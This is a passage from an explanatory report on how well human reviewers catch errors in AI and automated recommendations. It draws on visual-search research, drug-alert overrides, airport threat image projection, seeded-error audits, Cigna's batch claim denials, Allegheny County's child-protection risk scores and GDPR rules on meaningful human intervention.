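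Greater acceptance of the model can also improve accuracy indirectly, if people would otherwise rely on a worse source. This could not happen in the Swiss experiment, because the alternative was an equally good human estimate. If everyone who declined the model had relied on a worse source instead, the experiment's figures imply that allowing adjustments would have lowered the overall error only if that source was off by more than about 24 percentile ranks. The unadjusted estimates were off by 17.4.

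### Which tasks to automate

The evidence favours automating frequent, narrow decisions when the AI has beaten the actual reviewers on recent cases and the reviewers have no extra information. The organisation must also be able to find out soon afterwards which decisions were wrong, and the errors must be minor or reversible. Predicting a mathematics score from a form meets most of these conditions. So does approving many routine commands from a coding agent, where an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

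The evidence does not favour removing people from tasks they do better than the AI, or from tasks where they have shown that they use information it lacks. It also does not support full automation where nobody can establish which decisions were right, because there is then no basis for claiming that the AI is better.

Writing is another area where people often improve on the AI. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations for end-of-life care. About 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised drafts. The physicians rewrote the drafts rather than only accepting or rejecting them. The study used scenarios rather than real families.

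Many tasks contain both kinds of case. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts first evaluate a sample of an AI's answers. The organisation then uses these evaluations to set a rule for which answers to release automatically and which to send to experts. The aim is to release as many as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar similarly wants AI to read the scans on which it is confident and clinicians to read the others.

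The recruiters' employer could try the same division, letting the AI decide the clear cases and sending only the close calls to a recruiter. The recruiters were told that the AI's mistakes were on close calls. This division would improve on the AI alone only if recruiters are better than the AI at those cases, and Dell'Acqua's published averages don't separate close calls from clear cases.

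## Baggage screening and drug alerts: rare errors and frequent false alarms

People who review AI recommendations face two problems that researchers studied long before generative AI. Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb, and people who search for something rare tend to miss it. Doctors who prescribe by computer see so many needless warnings that they also dismiss some important ones. Airports plant fake weapons among real bags to measure how often officers miss them, and other organisations could test their reviewers in a similar way.

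### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search displays that looked somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff found the same pattern when people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). The table gives their results for the ten people who could not correct their answers, with d′ calculated from the average rates.

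| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

People could distinguish displays with a tool from displays without one equally well at all three frequencies. As tools became rarer, people needed more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more tools and raised fewer false alarms.

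Signal detection theory describes this as a change of threshold. Suppose each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. For correct items, the evidence varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and for wrong items it varies around d′. The reviewer refuses an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold k. If a share p of items is wrong, a missed error costs L and a wrong refusal costs M, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

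k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)M / (pL)] / d′.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, the best threshold is 1.0 when half of the items are wrong, and the reviewer catches 84% of errors. When 1% are wrong, the best threshold rises to 3.3 and the catch rate falls to 10%. Missing most rare errors can therefore be sensible if a missed error is no worse than a false alarm. But in the invoice example, where 2% of payments are wrong and a missed error costs 50 times as much as a wrong refusal, the best threshold is again about 1.0, so a clerk who becomes less suspicious because errors are rare increases the expected losses.

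*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a very large effect on the threshold (1.8 standard deviations) and little or none on sensitivity (0.13, which could be due to chance). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

The effect also appeared in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the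 clinic.

The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and 1.8. The radiologists may therefore have been less able to recognise cancer in the clinic, as well as less willing to report it. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Some misses happen simply because people answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff let ten other people press a key to reverse their previous answer. When tools were rare, they missed 27% at first but only 10% after corrections, having noticed many of the tools just after pressing "no". An approval screen could similarly hold each payment for a minute so that the clerk can reverse the approval. This probably helps most with rapid, repetitive approvals, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged under three seconds per display. Chen and Howe (2016),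 in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite later research in which neither correcting nor confirming answers solved the problem in harder searches.

### The decline of attention over time

A different problem is that people can miss more signals the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth first measured this in 1948, prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

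Mackworth's watchers could miss a signal by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, the image stays until the expert moves on. A radiologist can still miss a rare cancer, even with unlimited time and no fatigue. Fleck and Mitroff's participants did the rare-tool block either first or last, and the order made no systematic difference, so tiredness does not seem to explain their misses.

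The two problems can overlap. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets. In the coding-agent study, the fall in the catch rate after 50 permission prompts could reflect tiredness, or testers having learned that commands were rarely dangerous. A break would help with tiredness, but dangerous commands would still be rare.

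A reviewer who handles 500 AI recommendations a day encounters 50 errors a day if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only one every two days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. At the lower rate, if wrong amounts, wrong account numbers, wrong dates and duplicates are equally common, the reviewer encounters each type about once every eight working days.

*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-scanning game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

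Suppose the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40% when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. Errors that get through still drop from ten a day to three every ten days, so the company is much better off with the better AI. But the reviewer now stops only one error a week. At fifty cents per review, as in the invoice example, stopping each error costs the company $1,250.

### Drug alerts and reflexive rejection

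When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the system may warn about an allergy, a duplicate or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or dismiss the warning, and many doctors dismiss nearly all warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, the system produced more than three alerts per medication ordered.

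Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many. It can lead to reflexive rejection, in which a doctor dismisses a warning without examining it. The doctor would have dismissed a correct warning too, so d′ is zero, as it is for reflexive approval.

Like an approval rate, a dismissal rate alone can't show whether people are careless, because many warnings deserve dismissal. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 medications whose warnings doctors often dismissed, and judged only 7.3% of the alerts, about 1 in 14, clinically relevant.

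Other researchers checked samples of dismissed warnings against patients' records, with very different results.

| Study | Type of alert | Alerts dismissed | Sampled dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interactions | 60% | 68% of 496 |
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | Drugs that may be unsafe with poor kidney function | 78% | 29% of 289 |

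In the kidney study, most dismissals were mistakes. If the sample was typical and every accepted alert was correct, doctors dismissed about 72% of the correct alerts. Prescribers with more than 20 kidney alerts dismissed 90.5% of them, while the others dismissed 70% on average. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but the prescribers who saw more alerts may also have had different patients. In the drug-interaction study, inappropriate dismissals exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Its sample came from the 62 clinicians who dismissed the most alerts, so it may not represent other clinicians.

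The obvious remedy is to remove low-value alerts. The Harvard-affiliated practices in the drug-interaction study had already limited unimportant alerts, and their clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts they saw, compared with 5% in the Saudi hospitals. This is weak evidence that cutting alerts works, because the two places also differed in their patients, their software and the kinds of alert they showed. The overall acceptance rate is also a poor test, because it rises automatically when a hospital removes alerts that nobody accepted. A better test is to compare how often doctors accept the important alerts before and after the change.

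Cutting alerts can be worthwhile even if a few useful ones are lost. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts a week, of which seven matter, and accepts 30% of those seven. If the hospital removes 60 alerts, including one that matters, the doctor needs to accept only 35% of the remaining six to catch as many as before. Sending reviewers only the riskiest cases, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did with its second reader, has a similar effect, because a larger share of the cases they see need their attention.

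### False weapons in real bags

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. If the security officer reports the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) give three purposes for the system in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*: to show officers weapons more often, to give them feedback and to measure their catch rate. Typical catch rates are about 80–90%. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain officers whose rate is too low, and these officers must pass a test before they return to screening.

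The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. However, the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the improvement is or what causes it.

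Becker and colleagues tested the principle in the laboratory with students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised detection of the other, rare targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain these results.

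A company that plants only wrong amounts may therefore make its clerks better at spotting wrong amounts but not wrong account numbers. Becker and colleagues caution that weapons vary much more than letters, so planting every kind often enough could be impractical.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result. They compared double reading with a single reader who saw many planted targets, keeping the workload the same. The participants were young adults without medical training, who looked for letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in the other. With the discs, planting targets raised both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. But double reading is a demanding comparison, and most AI recommendations have only one reviewer. Greater suspicion can also be worthwhile without better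 sensitivity when errors are expensive, as in the invoice example.

### Seeded errors in AI review

Seeded errors can do the same for AI recommendations, giving reviewers practice and measuring their catch rate. In Caruso and colleagues' results, feedback after every item made the effect of rarity larger, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was wrong. This suggests giving feedback only on the seeded errors.

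The measurement takes more errors than a manager might expect. With n seeded errors and a true catch rate h, the 95% interval is roughly

h ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n).

If the true detection rate is 50%, 100 seeded errors give an interval of about 40% to 60%, and 400 narrow it to 45% to 55%. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% after a redesign, the organisation needs nearly 400 seeded errors before the change and another 400 after it.

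A reviewer who handles 500 items a day, including five seeded errors, needs 20 working days to see 100 seeded errors. Measuring four types of error with the same precision would take 80 days. Ten reviewers together would see 100 in two days, but the result would apply only to the team as a whole, and one member who approves everything could go unnoticed.

Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, five seeded errors a day raise the share of errors to about 1.1%, or roughly one in every 90 items, which should make reviewers more suspicious. They would probably catch a smaller share of errors after the seeding stopped, so an organisation that relies on the measured rate has to keep seeding.

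Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors that the same reviewer misses. If a clerk misses 60% of the AI's errors and 20% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test greatly overstates how well the clerk catches the AI's errors. To calculate the ratio, experts must find real errors among items that the clerk has already approved. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would have to re-examine 10,000 payments to find at most ten errors.

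### Conditions for review and their indicators

Ghanem's July 2026 paper is about AI that writes, defends and tests software, but its conditions for human review apply more widely. It pairs each condition with evidence that an auditor could collect.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task without the AI | Unaided catch rate on seeded errors |
| There is enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
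| The reviewer sees the evidence and the AI's uncertainty | Missing fields in the decision records |
| The reviewer judges before seeing the AI's answer | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record; disagreement rate |
| The reviewer stays alert | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate compared with the AI's error rate |
| The reviewer is independent of the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
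| Someone can stop the system in time | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Of the indicators, only the catch rates show directly whether reviewers stop errors. A company could meet the condition on judging first in every case and gain nothing, since judging first didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so it can't show that meeting all seven conditions will help an organisation catch more errors.

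Ghanem also argues that someone who never overrides an AI with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. A lack of overrides is a useful warning sign, but it takes longer to interpret when errors are rare. If a reviewer checks 500 items a day, the AI is wrong on 0.1% of them, and the reviewer catches half of those errors, the chance of finding none is about 29% in a five-day week and about 5% in 12 working days.

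When volumes are high, Ghanem predicts that letting the AI act within set limits and auditing a sample would catch more errors than having people approve every action. That depends on the size of the sample. If hurried reviewers catch 20% of errors and careful auditors catch 80%, the auditors must examine at least a quarter of all items to find as many. Because audits come after the action, this approach suits actions that the organisation can undo. A smaller audit may still be worthwhile if it reveals a fault that the developer can fix for every future case.

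### Cost, recognisable errors and mix-ups

Reviewing the seeded errors is cheap. If they make up 1% of the queue and a review costs fifty cents, they add half a cent to the cost of each real invoice. Each percentage point they add to the catch rate is worth 20 cents per invoice in the original example, and still one cent if the AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The experts' time to create realistic errors, and any extra false alarms if reviewers become too suspicious, are likely to cost more.

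Creating realistic errors is difficult even for airports. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 security officers to rate 600 projected images. After adjusting for how the images were chosen, they estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Officers may learn to look for these oddities instead of weapons, which would inflate their measured catch rate.

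Officers at the airport caught 88% of the projected weapons. Even if they caught all of the 34% that looked unrealistic, they must have caught about 82% of the others, which limits how much the unrealistic images could have inflated the detection rate. An organisation that seeds AI errors could make the same calculation after asking reviewers which ones looked fake. Ghanem recommends keeping the test set confidential and changing it regularly. Copying the AI's real mistakes, as the researchers did for the emissions tables, should also make the seeded errors harder to recognise.

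A seeded error that a reviewer approves must not take effect. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and identification numbers and kept them out of the official results. They did not tell a radiologist that a case was planted until the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case during the clinical work, and the researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits. However, the method took a lot of improvised work, and a hospital would need to build it into its software.

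The opposite mistake, taking a real error for a test, is more dangerous because the reviewer may treat the error casually. The organisation can reduce this risk by requiring the same response to real and seeded errors, and by waiting until the reviewer has answered before revealing that an error was seeded. It can still tell reviewers in advance that some cases will be tests, as Chen and Howe told their participants, without saying which ones.

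## Insurance doctors and child-protection screeners: time, information and power to refuse

Seeded errors can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, which depends partly on their working conditions. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly approved payment denials in batches, averaging 1.2 seconds per denial. Call screeners at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could look up a family's records and followed a computer's risk score less often when a technical fault had made it wrong.

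### Batches of denials at Cigna

US health insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment that they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the refusal. A March 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna handled these reviews, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Normally a nurse screens the claim, then it is reviewed by a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay for inexpensive tests without question.

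A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", made these denials quick to issue. Cigna drew up a list of the diagnoses that justify each test or treatment, and software checks every bill against it. If the diagnosis is listed for that test or treatment, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs off on denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

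According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, Cigna would have needed about 75 of them working full-time.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it sped up payment for about 50 low-cost procedures, such as vitamin D tests. The review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for what Cigna refused to pay. Cigna adds on a fact page that the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it examined. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025),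 a court filing in which patients and Cigna each set out their case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate.

If the 94% figure also held in 2022, the software examined about five million claims in those two months. Payment was fully automated, and only denials needed a person's approval. This division of work is reasonable if the doctors can recognise a wrong denial.

The doctors have to accept or refuse PxDx's recommendations whether or not it counts as AI, but its simplicity affects which errors they need to catch. Software compares two codes more reliably than a doctor can, so most wrong denials probably come from something the codes leave out, such as a symptom that the list does not cover. A doctor would need the patient's records to find these errors, and former employees said that the medical directors did not see them. Cigna said in the *Joint Scheduling Report* that the directors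 reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. On either account, spending five minutes on the same screen might not have helped much.

Even a reviewer who consults the records can get a case wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

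ProPublica does not report what share of the denials were wrong or how often doctors refused to sign one, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. Appeals are a poor substitute because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported on a congressional inquiry into PxDx, which noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment and won about 80% of those appeals. These appeals involved different plans and a different kind of decision, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

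The low appeal rate also weakens the financial case for careful review. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, so Cigna could have paid for a review of each denial and kept most of the saving. But suppose a $350 claim is wrongly denied, 5% of patients appeal, and every appeal succeeds. Leaving the error alone costs whoever pays the claim an average of $17.50, while correcting it costs the full $350.

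According to the fact page, the savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and Cigna's medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. But the client still saves money when a wrong denial stands. If the patient's $350 loss counts too, a five-minute review that catches half of the wrong denials is worth its cost when more than about 7% of denials are wrong.

### The lawsuit and the laws on physician review

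Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not establish that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

The patients alleged that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors signed the denials. The court disagreed, holding that the plain language of the plans does not let Cigna leave the decision to an algorithm "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent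 licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In the court's view, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

The court dismissed the patients' legal claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified a plan term entitling them to the treatment. The remaining legal claims concern who made the decision, so the patients could win those even if a careful doctor would have denied every one of their insurance claims.

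By August 2026, after a third withdrew in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained, only one of whom still had a claim under California law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone affected, and March 2027 for the last brief on that question. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is in progress in Connecticut.

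Some states have made their laws more specific. Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity, and the professional who decides must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. These rules cover what doctors must consider and how independently they must decide, but they set no minimum review time and don't require insurers to measure how many wrong denials their doctors catch.

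Federal law limits how states can regulate employers' health plans, but the California court held that it does not override the state's physician-review rule, because that rule regulates insurance. Insurers can no longer offer Californians a cheaper policy under which no health professional decides what care is necessary. But state insurance laws generally do not apply to plans that employers fund themselves, so many American workers lack this protection.

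### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County's call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the risk that the county will remove a child from home and the risk that someone will report the child again. If the removal risk scores 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a screener who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

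After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from false information. Most of the scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed score and the correct one. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

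The screeners took the tool into account. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could. The table shows what they did when the score was wrong.

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
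|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that should not have appeared | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | about 30% |

Screeners shown a score of 11–15 were about twice as likely to investigate if the correct score was higher, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They closed 43% of cases mistakenly labelled "mandatory", compared with 34% of all cases with that label. Below the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction of scores that were too high.

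The results of the investigations suggest that the screeners were right to investigate the underestimated cases. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11–15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

A "wrong" score in this study means one that differs from what the model should have shown. Even a correctly calculated score may be a poor guide to a child's safety, and a screener can have good reasons to close a high-scoring case, such as a recent investigation. The figures therefore measure how screeners dealt with a software fault, but not how often they made the right decision about a child.

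The screeners had the information from the call and could search the county's records on the family, including earlier child-protection cases and criminal history. When the tool wrongly counted zero earlier cases, the records still showed the true number. The screeners also had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this access to information and this experience both helped, though they could not test either one. The tool did not show the information behind a score. The researchers suggest that showing it might have exposed the error, or might have discouraged screeners from opening the full records.

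This fault was unusually easy for people to correct, because the right information was available elsewhere in the system. If the county's records had been wrong, they would have misled the screeners as well as the tool.

The screeners may not have noticed any errors. A screener who ignored the score and judged from the call and the records would also disagree with wrong scores more often, because the same records determine the correct score. Consistent with this, screeners investigated cases that deserved the "mandatory" label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. But if the displayed score did not influence these decisions, it is hard to explain why the rate rose from 58% to 71% after the launch. The launch may have led screeners to pay more attention to the records.

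### Later findings, critics and Spain's VioGén

A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with screeners making the decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the tool alone. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. This is evidence that they contributed something the score lacked, though a smaller gap does not by itself mean that they identified more of the children in danger.

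Anna Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners' reliance on the tool also depended on organisational pressure. Screeners had information about a case that the model lacked, but they also had to consider how the agency expected them to use the score.

Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the public records behind the tool contain far more about poor families, who depend on public services, than about families who can pay for private help. A screener who checks the score against the same records may repeat this bias. The call itself is more independent evidence, although callers can be biased too. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool's launch did not clearly widen or narrow racial gaps in investigation rates, but they did not examine whether the county's records were fair.

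Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to people who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system proposes a risk level, which they can raise. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the proposed level in about 95% of cases, but this figure doesn't show what share of the wrong levels they caught. In January 2025, the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest level, "no appreciable risk". That change should limit the harm from some scores that are too low, even if officers accept them as often as before.

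### Time, evidence and authority to refuse

Neither Cigna nor Allegheny County ran an experiment on working conditions. Their reviewers also differ in profession, task and the kind of recommendation they review. Information about Cigna's doctors comes mainly from leaked documents, interviews and an unfinished lawsuit, while the Allegheny figures come from a statistical study.

| | Cigna, as reported | Allegheny County |
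|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | about 150,000 denials | about 330 in the study |
| Evidence besides the recommendation | Billing codes, coverage policy, basic claim details | Information from the call, county records |
| Formal power to refuse | Medical director could decline to approve | Supervisor's approval needed for "mandatory" cases |
| Recommendations refused | Not reported | 34% of "mandatory" labels |

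If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors cannot have read patients' records, however conscientious they were. The figure does not show how many errors they would have caught with more time. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report how long the screeners spent on each case, though they mention time to inspect the records as one likely reason for the good results.

Time and evidence probably help reviewers only when they have both. A Cigna doctor with five minutes but no patient file could do little more than repeat the software's comparison of codes, and one second would be too short to open the file. An insurer could test this by randomly assigning denials to a short or long review, with or without the patient's file, and having independent doctors judge which denials were wrong.

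Formal authority to refuse seems to explain less. The screeners had less freedom to reject a "mandatory" label than Cigna's doctors had, on paper, to reject a denial, yet the screeners rejected the label in about a third of cases. Informal pressure may matter more. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, so a doctor who stopped to examine claims would have stood out. Removing one claim from a batch may also have taken more work than approving the whole batch, much as typing a correction took extra work in the emissions experiment.

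### Who takes the blame

Reviewers also have to consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Suppose a screener closes a case labelled "mandatory" and the child is later hurt. There will be a record that the screener overrode a warning and that a supervisor agreed. If the screener instead follows a score that is too high, a family goes through a needless investigation, but the screener can cite the score to justify the decision.

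Screeners could similarly have used a low score as an excuse to close a case, yet they still investigated about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. They may have feared missing a child in danger more than contradicting the tool. This would also explain why they were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, but the study did not examine their motives.

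Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame a human operator who had little control over what an automated system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. John Naughton's column *Moral crumple zones* cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed as examples.

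The argument applies to reviewers who have responsibility but no practical way to catch errors. The company can present their approval as a safeguard and blame them when an error gets through.

Part of this fits Cigna. The letter refusing to pay for van Terheyden's test carried a medical director's signature, and ProPublica published the names of several directors and how many claims they had denied. But the patients sued the company, not the doctors. Cigna argued in its defence that it had complied with the rules because doctors approved the denials. The signatures could therefore have protected the company even if nobody blamed the doctors.

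A doctor who signs a statement that a test was unnecessary, knowing that nobody has looked at the patient's records, bears some responsibility for it, even with limited control over the process. The managers who designed the process bear more, because they decide how many cases each doctor receives and what appears on the screen. An organisation that wants to hold a reviewer responsible for a missed error should first be able to show that the reviewer had the time and evidence to find it and could have refused without being penalised.

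## European law on what counts as human review

The court in the Cigna case had to consider whether a doctor who only pushes a button has made a decision, and two European laws raise similar questions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts important decisions about people that are made without real human involvement. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Both laws rule out some kinds of sham review, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a conscientious reviewer who misses most errors could probably satisfy either law.

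### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

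Human review can come before or after the decision. If someone takes a real part in making the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. Otherwise, someone may have to review the case later if the person affected objects. An organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to add a reviewer, even one who never changes a decision.

European data protection authorities anticipated reflexive approval in guidelines they last revised in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes the main passage. An organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence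 to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

A loan officer who approves every recommended refusal as soon as it appears fails this test. The failure is hard to prove, because reflexive approval and deliberate agreement leave the same record. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its data protection principles. A log of reviewers' names and clicks would be poor evidence of real involvement. A bank could produce better evidence by planting errors among its cases and recording how often its officers caught them.

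An officer who studies every file but still misses most errors would probably pass the guidelines' test, as would the physicians who listened to each heart sound but often deferred to a failing AI. An officer who overturns one refusal in five at random has an "actual influence" on the results without improving them. That officer would meet the guidelines' requirement of influence but should fail their requirement to consider the data.

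The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that "meaningful" intervention is still not fully defined. The EDPS (2025), which supervises the EU's own institutions, warns that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic. It recommends practical measures to make oversight work but does not interpret the law.

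The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among the member states' governments dropped the change.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

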